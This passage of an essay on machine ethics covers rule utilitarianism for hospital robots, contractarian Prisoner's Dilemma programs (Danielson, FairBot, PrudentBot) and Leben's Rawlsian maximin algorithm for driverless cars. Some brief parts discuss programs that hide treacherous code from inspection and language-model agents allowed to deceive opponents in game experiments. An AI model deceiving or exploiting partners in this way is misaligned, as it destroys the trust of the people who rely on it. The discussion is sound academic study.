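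He also suggested that a rule-based governor, one of the techniques in Nallur's survey, might implement the two-level design. A governor blocks any action that would break an existing rule, but the robot would need another component to calculate utility when no rule applies.

Hooker argues that if people settle conflicts between rules by calculating utility, they will lose confidence in the rules. In 2018 Bauer replied that this was not a problem for machines, since confidence is not a factor for them. In his 2020 commentary he argued instead that a calculator could increase confidence, because it resolves conflicts definitively. Here he at least recognises that people have to trust the machine. But a nurse who wants to know whether the robot will come at four can't find out from a calculation she can't see.

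### Why obey when breaking the rule does more good?

In 1712 the philosopher George Berkeley wrote that moral rules aim at the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Critics call this rule worship, because it seems irrational to obey a rule meant to do good when breaking it would do more good. Suppose the hospital robot knows for certain that going to the second ward would do one unit more good and would never make any nurse trust bookings less. Rule utilitarians still conclude that it should keep the booking.

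Arguing that robots never have such certainty does not defend the rule-utilitarian verdict, because act utilitarians can accept that as a reason to build robots that keep bookings. *Some specifics on two-level utilitarianism* similarly holds that an act-utilitarian surgeon should not kill one patient for organs that would save five.

Hooker defends rule utilitarianism without assuming that people must always do the most good. As Hooker and Fletcher (2008) explain in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, he argues that it fits people's considered moral convictions better than other theories do and justifies those convictions impartially. For example, most people think that a slightly better opportunity is no excuse for breaking a promise. Their convictions about robots are less settled. A nurse can resent a colleague who breaks a promise to her, but it isn't clear that a delivery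 robot owes her anything, so Hooker's argument gives less support to a rule for robots.

His code also includes a rule to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. If the second ward needs a drug for a patient in cardiac arrest, the robot should go. The robot therefore passes up only modest gains by keeping to its rules, so the objection is much less worrying in practice. However, a programmer has to specify what counts as a disaster and how likely it must be before the robot breaks a rule, so the robot still has to make some forecasts.

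Designers can't avoid the issue by including both theories. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains a constitution for a consequentialist AI agent. One article counts an action, rule or motive as right to the extent that it promotes the good. Another, the rule-consequentialist test, counts acts as wrong if they violate rules whose public acceptance would have the best results. A hospital robot would go to the second ward if it applied the first article to its actions, but would keep its booking if it applied the rule-consequentialist test.

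*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) defends some exceptions on different grounds. It treats rules as approximations, which save time and computation, of what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate each case. A machine that applies rules on this basis is justified in making an exception if it can establish that everyone affected would agree to it. So the robot may go to the second ward if the people in the first ward would agree, but not merely because going there would produce one more unit of good.

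### Collapse and the cost of an exception

The opposite objection, known as the collapse objection, is that rule utilitarianism turns into act utilitarianism once its rules have enough useful exceptions. "Keep bookings" becomes "keep bookings unless breaking them does more good". Each exception also changes how the act is described, and the choice of description decided the verdicts of the medical logic program. According to *Moral Thinking and Common Morality* (2021), Hare accepted this conclusion and argued that act and rule consequentialism necessarily collapse into one another.

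Rules can also turn into calculations because of how engineers write them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that a utility function can express rule-based ethics if it scores each possible history by the number and severity of the rules the agent breaks. Suppose the hospital robot loses 3 units for dropping a booking. It will drop the booking whenever leaving would gain more than 3 units, because the rule is now one more number in its calculation. A very large penalty would stop the robot from trading bookings for other benefits, but it would still drop one booking to avoid dropping two later.

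Hooker answers the collapse objection by arguing that complex and demanding rules take more effort to internalize. Hooker and Fletcher note that this effort must be repeated with every new generation. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* adds that making everyone as impartial as act consequentialism requires would take enormous effort. At some point the burden of teaching another exception outweighs its benefit, so the best code stops well short of act utilitarianism.

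A manufacturer, by contrast, can copy thousands of exceptions to every robot overnight. In his definition, Hooker selects rules for each new generation, but he and Fletcher exclude generations whose natures differ from ours because of genetic engineering or another technological breakthrough. Robots differ from human infants at least as much as people in those generations would.

A rule utilitarian could hold robots to the code that is best for humans, since Hooker assumes that the basic moral rules are the same for everyone. This preserves Hooker's reply, but robots would have to give up useful exceptions merely because children would find them hard to learn. The alternative is a separate code for robots, but then Hooker's reply works only if exceptions have some drawback that remains even when the code is easy to copy.

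One such cost falls on the people around the robots. Suppose an exception for pavement robots does 2 units of good a year. Teaching the same exception to people would cost 5 units a year, since there are always new people to teach, while copying it to the robots costs 0.01. But 1,000 pedestrians can no longer predict the robots as well, and each of them loses 0.01 units a year in hesitation and worry. (All the numbers are invented.)

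| | Humans | Robots, counting only copying | Robots, counting pedestrians too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the exception | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teaching or copying | −5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Lost predictability | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Net value per year | −3 | +1.99 | −8.01 |

The human column has no separate entry for lost predictability because, when nearly everyone learns a code, the people who make exceptions are also the people who need to expect them. Copying an exception to a robot does not teach pedestrians to expect it, so they have to learn about it separately or live with a robot they understand less well.

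Hooker's reply can therefore still hold when copying is easy, but only in some places. With these numbers, the exception is worth having if it affects fewer than 199 people. In a warehouse with 20 workers, its net value is +1.79. If pedestrians soon get used to the exception and their loss of 10 units happens only once, the benefits make up for it in just over five years. Some exceptions may cause no loss because people already expect them. For example, pedestrians would probably be more surprised if a robot failed to swerve to avoid a child. The argument therefore supports rules that people understand, even if the list is long.

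An act-utilitarian designer would count the pedestrians too. Installing an exception in a fleet is a single act, and its consequences include everything the robots do as a result. If one company runs all the robots, its decision to install a rule is nearly equivalent to general adoption of that rule, so act and rule utilitarianism will tend to recommend the same software. They still disagree about whether a robot acts wrongly when it does slightly more good by breaking a good rule.

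### Other reasons to limit a robot's exceptions

People's safety may also depend on robots being predictable. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* favours consequentialism but suggests that researchers have often considered duty-based machines partly because such machines seem predictable and therefore safer. Predictability matters much less when a robot is sorting boxes in an empty storeroom, so it can't justify strict rules everywhere.

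Testing gives engineers another reason to limit exceptions. If a rule depends on three yes-or-no conditions, they can try all eight combinations. With ten conditions there are 1,024, and every further condition doubles the number. But they only have to test each version of the software once, however many robots use it, so they can justify more exceptions for a large fleet than for a small one.

A utility calculator can be harder to test than a written rule because its choices depend on how it models the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an AI's past choices can tell an observer about its choices in a changed environment. Two internal models may fit the same past behaviour but favour opposite decisions after the change. The observer can rule out a decision only if, under every internal model that fits the data, the AI would prefer some alternative.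 In the paper, weak predictability means that the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strong predictability means ruling out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision. Engineers can check directly what a written rule forbids, though they still need to test the sensors that the robot uses to detect when the rule applies.

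Small forecasting errors can change a utility calculator's decision. In Hooker's example, if the chance of the good outcome is 37 per cent instead of the forecast 40, the expected value falls from 0.2 to −0.04 and the robot should not act. Designers who write rules also make forecasts, and every robot that follows a bad rule repeats the same mistake. But designers can check their forecasts against records from the whole fleet.

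People can also manipulate a robot that responds to need. If nurses learn that the word "urgent" brings the robot immediately, some will use it for ordinary deliveries, and wards with more honest nurses will wait longer. A strict booking rule removes this incentive, although an exception for emergencies brings some of it back. But strict rules also make a robot predictable, and people can exploit that. If a robot always stops for anyone in its path, a prankster can hold it up for as long as he likes.

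### Robots that comply among people who do not

A manufacturer can make all its robots follow the same code, but the robots share corridors and pavements with people. If 20 robots follow the code among 1,000 pedestrians who ignore it, only about 2 per cent of the agents comply. Hooker, by contrast, assumes that about 90 per cent of people accept his ideal code.

Suppose the best rule for a narrow corridor, if everyone followed it, would be that whoever arrives second waits. The robots follow it, but people in a hurry stop waiting their turn once they discover that the robots always give way, so at busy times the robots hardly get through. Driverless cars have a similar problem when most of the drivers around them break the speed limit.

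Partial compliance can also require robots to do more than their share. In an example of Hooker's, ten people fall off a ship while ten others on deck could each easily throw one lifejacket. If everyone followed the best code, one throw each would be enough. But if one of the ten on deck is a robot with the rule "throw one lifejacket" and the other nine do nothing, nine people are left in the water. Hooker avoids this result because his rules about doing good and preventing disaster aren't limited to a fair share. According to Hooker and Fletcher, the best rule for such cases requires those who can help to do so, up to a limit on their total self-sacrifice, so the robot should keep throwing. But a limit on self-sacrifice means little for a robot, since its help burdens its owner and whoever is waiting for its next delivery. Its designers would have to set some other limit.

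Michael Ridge proposes averaging a code's value over all levels of acceptance, which is meant to handle partial compliance better. His example is moral preaching, which seems overbearing if 90 per cent of people already accept good rules, but may be necessary if only 60 per cent do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's rule about doing good already covers such cases. It requires people to preach if preaching would help, they have no better way to do good, and it doesn't demand too much of them.

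They also object that a single extreme value can distort Ridge's average. In their example, code A has a value of 100 whether 100, 50 or 1 per cent of people accept it. Code B has a value of 323 at 100 per cent but −10 at the other two levels. B wins because its average is higher, at 101, even though it is much worse at two of the three levels. Right-of-way rules for robots could easily be like code B, working very well when all the traffic is robotic and badly when people are present.

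Ridge also considers codes with different rules for different levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher answer that people would need a great deal of effort to learn and remember so many rules. Robots would not have this problem. They could store one rule for corridors where most people wait their turn and another for corridors where few do. But the robot would have to estimate how many people follow the rule, perhaps after watching a corridor for only a few minutes. People would also have to work out which rule the robot was using. A hospital could limit the confusion by giving the robot only two settings and a light that shows which one is on.

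## Programs that keep agreements in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A robot that always waits its turn loses out once people stop waiting for theirs. For rule utilitarians, this is a question of which rules to design. Contractarians face a more basic problem, because whoever keeps an agreement that the other side breaks usually loses. Gauthier claimed that keeping agreements is still rational with the right partners. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson tested this claim in *Artificial Morality* (1992), using computer programs that he called robots, although they had no bodies and only played games with each other.

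### A game in which cheating pays

Suppose delivery robots from two rival companies meet in a hospital lobby. Each carries a parcel for the wing the other is heading to, so they agree to swap. Each robot can then deliver the parcel it has received, or dump it in a cupboard and save time. They will never meet again. Each owner starts with a payoff of 1/3. A robot that delivers the other company's parcel lowers its owner's payoff by 1/3, and an owner whose own parcel is delivered gains 2/3. Each cell of the table gives the payoff to this robot's owner first, then the payoff to the other robot's owner.

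| | The other robot delivers | The other robot dumps the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| **This robot delivers** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **This robot dumps the parcel** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Delivering counts as cooperating and dumping the parcel as defecting. Defecting brings 1 rather than 2/3 if the other robot cooperates, and 1/3 rather than 0 if it defects. So each robot does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, notes that a player who follows maximin and considers only its own payoffs will also defect, since the worst result of defecting (1/3) is better than the worst result of cooperating (0).

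Cooperation can be in a player's interest even without Hobbes's sovereign if the players meet repeatedly. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which each program played the same partner many times. The winner was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. According to Philipps, Danielson spent most of a weekend trying to write a program that would beat it, and failed. But Danielson did not count this kind of cooperation as moral, because a selfish player would do the same for future gains. He and Gauthier wanted to know whether cooperation could be rational between players who meet only once.

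### When constraint pays

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximizer* chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff on each occasion, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that the argument has two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to constrain oneself, because other agents with that disposition will then cooperate. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The second step is hard to accept when the agents are people, who can change their minds after the other party has delivered. It is less of a problem for a robot, because its owner chooses the program in advance and the robot simply runs it.

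The first step depends on how well agents can recognise each other. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and $p$ the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate. Let $q$ be the chance that a constrained maximizer, on meeting a straightforward one, mistakes it for a cooperator and is exploited. In all other meetings both agents defect and each gets 1/3.

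A constrained maximizer gains an extra 1/3 when it meets and recognises another, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer exploits it. Its expected payoff is

$$E_C = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{rp}{3} - \frac{(1-r)q}{3}.$$

A straightforward maximizer gets more than 1/3 only when it exploits someone, which brings an extra 2/3:

$$E_S = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2rq}{3}.$$

Constraint pays when $E_C > E_S$. Subtracting 1/3 from both sides and multiplying by 3 gives $rp - (1-r)q > 2rq$, or $rp > (1+r)q$. Dividing by $rq$ gives Gauthier's condition for these payoffs:

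$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

$p$ must be more than three times $q$ if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times $q$ if only a tenth is. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. Constrained agents then do better than straightforward maximizers if they make up more than about 29 per cent of the population. At 50 per cent, their expected payoff is 0.45, compared with 0.40 for straightforward maximizers.

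Gauthier's argument does not show that agents always benefit from being constrained, because the first few honest agents among many cheats would lose out by being honest unless they mostly met each other. A robot manufacturer might avoid this problem by releasing a large fleet at once.

### Danielson's players

Danielson wrote his players in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and let them read each other's programs before they moved. With perfect reading, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, so constraint pays however few constrained agents there are. Philipps describes four types of player:

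- An *unconditional cooperator* always cooperates.
- A *straightforward maximizer* defects to get the most it can.
- A *conditional cooperator*, based on Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it.
- A *reciprocal cooperator*, which Danielson introduced, cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. It defects against unconditional cooperators.

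The next table shows what each player earns against each type. The payoffs are calculated from these descriptions, not taken from Danielson's tournaments, and are multiplied by three to avoid fractions.

| Player | Against unconditional | Against straightforward | Against conditional | Against reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
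| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The reciprocal cooperator, which Danielson defends as more rational than Gauthier's player, ranks first. Its entire lead over the conditional cooperator comes from exploiting the unconditional cooperator. Without that opponent, both would score 5.

Danielson's moral robots did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both get the worst result, whereas the worst result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate when the other player does not. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor are playing Chicken if each would most like the other to reverse, but would rather reverse than stay stuck.

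Conditional cooperation works less well in Chicken. A robot that refuses to give way to a stubborn one stays stuck too, although it would do better to reverse. Philipps argues that a bully does well by giving way to tough players and pushing past soft ones. He suggests that lawmakers may therefore have more reason to intervene in situations like Chicken than in ones like the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could make a right-of-way rule for the corridor.

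### Exploiting those who set no conditions

Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exposes a gap in Gauthier's argument. If constraint is rational because it secures other people's cooperation, it is rational only towards those who would not cooperate otherwise. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, so a self-interested robot should let it deliver the parcel and give nothing in return. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who sells to everyone at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the customer bargains. Gauthier replied that a reciprocal cooperator would be a moral monster.

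Danielson responded that, in an evolving population, conditional cooperators help straightforward maximizers survive by cooperating with the unconditional cooperators that the maximizers exploit. The payoffs support this argument. In a population of these three types, straightforward maximizers do better than conditional cooperators whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they do better than straightforward maximizers in every mixture, because they also exploit unconditional cooperators but cooperate with each other. The unconditional cooperators die out first, and then the straightforward maximizers do too.

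Philipps repeats Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He then compares Danielson's reasoning with getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack, and concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. This is a serious problem for contractarians. Gauthier can call the reciprocal cooperator a monster, but he set out to justify morality to self-interested agents without first assuming that exploitation is wrong.

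A utilitarian can explain this more easily, because exploitation produces 3 points in total and mutual cooperation produces 4. But a rule utilitarian who imagines everyone accepting the same rule has no reason to prefer one cooperative rule to another. Everyone would cooperate whether they were all unconditional, conditional or reciprocal cooperators. The three rules give different results only when some agents don't follow them.

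Cooperators other than the unconditional ones can also be exploited. In later simulations, reported in *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) found that hierarchies could emerge in which some cooperators exploited others. He writes in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Morality*, that experiments and simulations in this field commonly give reciprocity and fairness a larger role and altruism a smaller one.

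### When each robot waits for the other

It is also unclear whether conditional cooperation is possible at all. Suppose robots A and B will each cooperate if the other will. Each then has to work out what the other will do. If each program runs the other to find out, neither ever finishes.

MacDonald (1996) reviews several answers from the debate. Richmond Campbell suggested that A could look for an observable sign that usually goes with a cooperative disposition. Holly Smith replied that a cheat could display the sign too. Danielson proposed that A examine the text of B's program without running it. A looks for a rule that makes B's cooperation conditional, and can decide whether to cooperate once it finds one.

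Paul Viminitz objects that a program might appear transparent while hiding treacherous code. MacDonald answers that Danielson's main claim is only that agents can cooperate without looping if they are transparent. In Danielson's simulated world, no program can misrepresent its decision procedure. This is a fair defence of the logic, but hospital robots have no such guarantee, because a company could send one program for inspection and run another.

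### Programs that cooperate on proof

Computer scientists have taken the idea of reading another player's code much further. A very simple program called CliqueBot cooperates only if its partner's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit it, but it refuses to cooperate even with a version of itself that differs by one character. Robots from rival companies would probably never cooperate if they followed this rule.

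Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove from its partner's code that the partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule.

In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". According to the theorem, it can then prove P itself. The derivation in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes roughly like this:

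1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its partner does. Since its partner is a copy, a proof of P would make P true, and the system can prove this from the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Mutual cooperation depends on what FairBot does when it finds no proof. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect ends up defecting against its copy, although it sounds more trusting than FairBot. The argument follows the same steps, with P as the statement that this program defects against its copy.

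A real program also has to stop searching for proofs eventually. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses DupocBot, which considers only proofs up to a certain length. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues shows that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though it might seem that each proof would have to contain another, without end, and so exceed any limit. Neither player can then do better by being the only one to switch programs.

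Duclaux and colleagues also let programs have incomplete information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency let players sustain more cooperation and led to more cooperation in a simulated evolving population. This fits Gauthier's formula, in which better recognition makes constraint more worthwhile.

FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. They designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. They defend this by arguing that a cold virus could be described as cooperating with us by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to help it spread in return.

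The example shows that people don't owe cooperation to everything that benefits them. But Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that if we cared about viruses nearly as much as about our friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. So whether exploitation is acceptable depends on whose well-being the payoffs include, and PrudentBot's reasoning doesn't determine that.

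They also say their results don't show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the proofs might take far too long to find.

### Tests with language models

Language models can read programs without proving anything about them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84.2 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names. More recent models may well do better.

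However, this test counts both TIT FOR TAT and an unconditional cooperator as cooperative. A model with a high score can often identify players that would exploit a trusting partner, but it may not be able to distinguish a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then asked agents based on the language model Kimi K2 to write programs that played the game for ten rounds. After each match, the agents could read their opponent's program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told to maximize their payoffs without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some could use deception, and some were told only to maximize their payoffs. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

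The researchers used these payoffs to simulate how a population would evolve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. In a second game, where agents collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture.

This is encouraging for cooperation in some settings, but it doesn't test Gauthier's claim about players who meet once. The programs played ten rounds, so they could use strategies like TIT FOR TAT, and they soon relied more on their opponents' past moves than on reading code. The 2026 experiments by Duclaux and colleagues are closer to a single meeting, but they used formally specified programs rather than language-model agents.

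### Partners with nothing to offer

Even a conditional cooperator cooperates only with partners who can give something back. If the second robot in the lobby has broken down and can't carry anything, delivering its parcel still leaves the first robot's owner 1/3 worse off but brings nothing in return, so there is no bargain to make.

The same reasoning applies to a person. If someone can neither help nor harm the robot's owner, a contract for mutual advantage gives the robot no reason to help them, or even to spare them. Such a person, for example a patient who cannot bargain, is worse off than an unconditional cooperator, who could at least start to set conditions. A contractarian can reply that relatives or the hospital would refuse to deal with a robot that harmed patients. The threat of refusal will often protect patients, but only if someone with bargaining power cares about them.

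Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, also starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma but is more concerned with what a society needs. He argues that agents who maximize their own payoffs tend to exploit other people's vulnerability, which destroys trust and the benefits of cooperation. He defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects others to behave well. In the lobby, a robot that delivers the other company's parcel is vulnerable because it may end up with the worst payoff.

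Societies protect trust through norms against killing, stealing and breaking promises, and through conventions such as driving on the right. People can follow these norms without negotiating each case. Kuipers concludes that designers must build robots that understand and follow them.

This is a good reason not to make robots that share the pavement with people reciprocal cooperators. A pedestrian who steps in front of a delivery robot has not read its code, and proofs about that code wouldn't help her much. She has not made her cooperation conditional on anything either. Most people are in that position most of the time, and if robots exploited them, everyone would have to be more careful.

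A norm against running people over also protects those who have nothing to offer, because it makes no exception for them. But Kuipers justifies such norms by the resources that a society gains when its members trust each other. If robots could neglect a few helpless people without anyone else losing trust, his argument would give the robots' designers no reason to prevent it.

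## A collision algorithm that protects the worst-off person

Rawls's contract gives more protection than Gauthier's to people who have nothing to bargain with, because the parties in the original position do not know what they have to offer. The philosopher Derek Leben has used Rawls's contract to decide what a driverless car should do when every manoeuvre might kill someone. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), he proposed that the car should compare manoeuvres by the lowest chance of survival each would give anyone. He developed the idea in a book, *Ethics for Robots* (2019).

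Engineers often tell Leben that such cases will hardly ever arise. He agrees that they are rare, but human drivers in the United States have around 30,000 fatal crashes a year, so even cars ten times as safe would have about 3,000. A car also has to rank possible collisions in ordinary driving, for example when it moves slightly away from a cyclist and towards a bus. Leben expects these small adjustments to add up over billions of journeys.

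### How the car chooses

Suppose a car with one passenger comes round a bend and finds two pedestrians in the road. It can swerve into a wall or brake and go straight on. For each manoeuvre, the car estimates each person's chance of survival and finds the lowest. It then picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is higher. The table uses invented numbers. Expected deaths are the sum of everyone's chances of dying, and the last column shows expected deaths with ten pedestrians instead of two.

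| | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths (two pedestrians) | Expected deaths (ten pedestrians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| **Go straight** | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 5.51 |

Under maximin, the car goes straight, because the worst-off person's chance of survival is 0.45 if it does and 0.40 if it swerves. A car that minimized expected deaths would swerve, but only because there are two pedestrians. With one, going straight would also minimize expected deaths, at 0.56 compared with 0.65 for swerving.

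Leben would base the survival estimates on crash records. They would depend on the speed and angle of the collision, how well protected each person is, and people's age and size if the car can detect them. He would include physical facts like age because they affect survival, but exclude social facts like religion or occupation. If the car detects that one pedestrian is elderly and lowers her estimated chance of survival from 0.45 to 0.35, the maximin choice changes to swerving.

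### Breaking ties

Suppose the wall is a little softer, so that the passenger's chance after a swerve is also 0.45. The lowest chances are now equal. Leben's earlier tie rule removed every copy of the tied value and compared what was left. In his book he switched to leximin, which removes only one copy from each side.

| | Chances of survival | Left under the earlier rule | Left under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
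| **Swerve** | 0.45, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| **Go straight** | 0.45, 0.45, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45, 0.99 |
| **Decision** | | go straight | swerve |

Leximin takes into account the second pedestrian, whose chance is 0.45, but the earlier rule does not. Leben switched to leximin because the earlier rule treats outcomes worth 1, 2 and 2 to three people as equal to outcomes worth 1, 1 and 2, although the first set is better for one person and worse for nobody. He still thinks Rawls would have preferred the earlier rule.

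### From the veil of ignorance to maximin

Leben's argument starts with a self-interested person behind the veil who must choose a manoeuvre without knowing whether she is the passenger or a pedestrian. She might turn out to be the worst-off person, so she wants that person to do as well as possible.

But self-interest doesn't obviously lead to maximin. If a self-interested person has an equal chance of being any of the three people, her average chance of survival is about 0.77 if the car swerves and 0.63 if it goes straight. With ten pedestrians, the averages are 0.90 and 0.50. She should therefore want the car to swerve.

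Leben accepts that a self-interested person would reason in this way if she knew how many people were in each position. On his "thick" version of the veil, however, she knows the positions but not these numbers, so she can't calculate an average. He concludes that it is in her interest to choose cautiously.

The car, however, has already counted the pedestrians, so Leben needs a reason to hide the number from the person whose choice the car is meant to follow. She could favour herself if she knew who she was, but knowing that there are ten pedestrians wouldn't help her do so. Leben's reason is that someone who knew that only one person in fifty was paralysed could discount that person's interests. This is a fair worry about designing a society, but it assumes that people should not accept a small chance of being badly off in exchange for a large chance of being well off, which is what the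 argument for maximin was supposed to establish.

### Does maximin solve the problem of cooperation?

Leben also has an argument that doesn't depend on the veil. He thinks human moral intuitions evolved because they helped self-interested creatures cooperate, and that moral theories are attempts to make those intuitions consistent. We can therefore test a theory by whether it produces cooperation, which he defines as an outcome that is better for everyone than what they would get if each player pursued only their own interests.

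Leben uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player, Sean, would gain 1,000 by exploiting the other, Ethan, who would get nothing. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. Exploitation has the highest total payoff, 1,000 compared with 4 for mutual cooperation. Maximin favours mutual cooperation, because its lowest payoff is 2, compared with 0 for exploitation. He claims that leximin produces cooperation in every game of this kind.

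That claim is too strong. Suppose two delivery companies can each share their maps or keep them private. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | B shares | B keeps its maps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 11, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **A keeps its maps** | 12, 0 | 10, 1 |

Each company does better by keeping its maps, whatever the other does, so without an agreement A gets 10 and B gets 1. Both would gain if both shared. But maximin picks the outcome in which only A shares, because its lowest payoff, 3, is higher than the lowest payoff in any other outcome. Company A would then get 3 instead of 10, so this is not cooperation by Leben's definition.

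Leben could avoid this result by comparing gains and losses instead of final payoffs. Measured from baselines of 10 and 1, mutual sharing gives each company a gain of 1, while the outcome that maximin picked gives A a loss of 7. Leximin would then choose mutual sharing. But this makes the result depend on what each party would have without an agreement, as in Gauthier's contract, and Rawls designed the veil to remove that kind of bargaining advantage.

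Leben proves that leximin never picks an option if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Maximising the sum of the payoffs also has this property, so the proof gives no reason to prefer leximin to utilitarianism. In a crash, moreover, cooperation may not be able to benefit everyone, because swerving is worse for the passenger and going straight is worse for the pedestrians. Leben thinks leximin works best in cooperation games, but he needs a further reason to think it is still the right rule when no mutual benefit is possible.

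### The lowest chance or the largest loss

In his general theory, Leben does measure gains and losses from people's present condition. Measuring this way makes no difference if everyone in the example starts with a survival chance of 0.99, because the passenger would lose 0.59 if the car swerved and each pedestrian would lose 0.54 if it went straight.

Whether the car compares final chances of survival or losses does matter if people start from different levels. Suppose the passenger is a patient on the way to hospital whose chance of survival is only 0.60 without a crash, and swerving would reduce it to 0.40. The lowest final chance is still 0.40 if the car swerves and 0.45 if it goes straight, so a car that compares final chances goes straight. But the patient would lose only 0.20 from a swerve, while a pedestrian would lose 0.54 if the car went straight, so a car that compares losses swerves.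 The second car protects the person with the most to lose, who need not be the worst off.

The same choice matters if the car multiplies each person's chance of survival by their remaining years of healthy life, a suggestion that Leben treats cautiously. He expects this to favour the young, but under maximin it can favour the old. Suppose an old man has 5 years left and a young woman has 30. The first manoeuvre gives him a 0.99 chance of survival and her 0.20, so the products are 4.95 and 6. The second gives him 0.80 and her 0.99, so the products are 4 and 29.7. Maximin picks the first because its lower product, 4.95, is higher than 4. The young woman then faces an 80 per cent chance of death so that the old man's can fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. If the car compared losses of life-years instead, it would pick the second manoeuvre.

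### Objections to maximin

Under maximin, the number of people a manoeuvre endangers matters only when there is a tie. In the first example the car would go straight even if there were a thousand pedestrians. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a summary of Leben's article, describes a case with four pedestrians. If the car slows down without swerving, each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves, the passenger has a 0.01 chance. In each case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. Under maximin the car doesn't swerve, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01, even though this results in 3.81 expected deaths instead of 1.03.

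According to the summary, Leben replies that this would seem less strange if we really did not know who we were going to be. He adds that any moral rule has counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. The first reply depends on hiding the number of pedestrians. The second is true, but it applies to every rule, so it doesn't support maximin in particular.

Very small differences in survival chances can also reverse the decision. With ten pedestrians, if the passenger's chance of surviving a swerve is 0.45, leximin requires the car to swerve, with 1.05 expected deaths. If the chance is 0.449, leximin requires it to go straight, with 5.51 expected deaths. No car can estimate survival that precisely. Leben counts people in a tie because the suffering of many is worse than the equal suffering of one. It is hard to see why that reason should not count at all when the suffering is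 almost equal.

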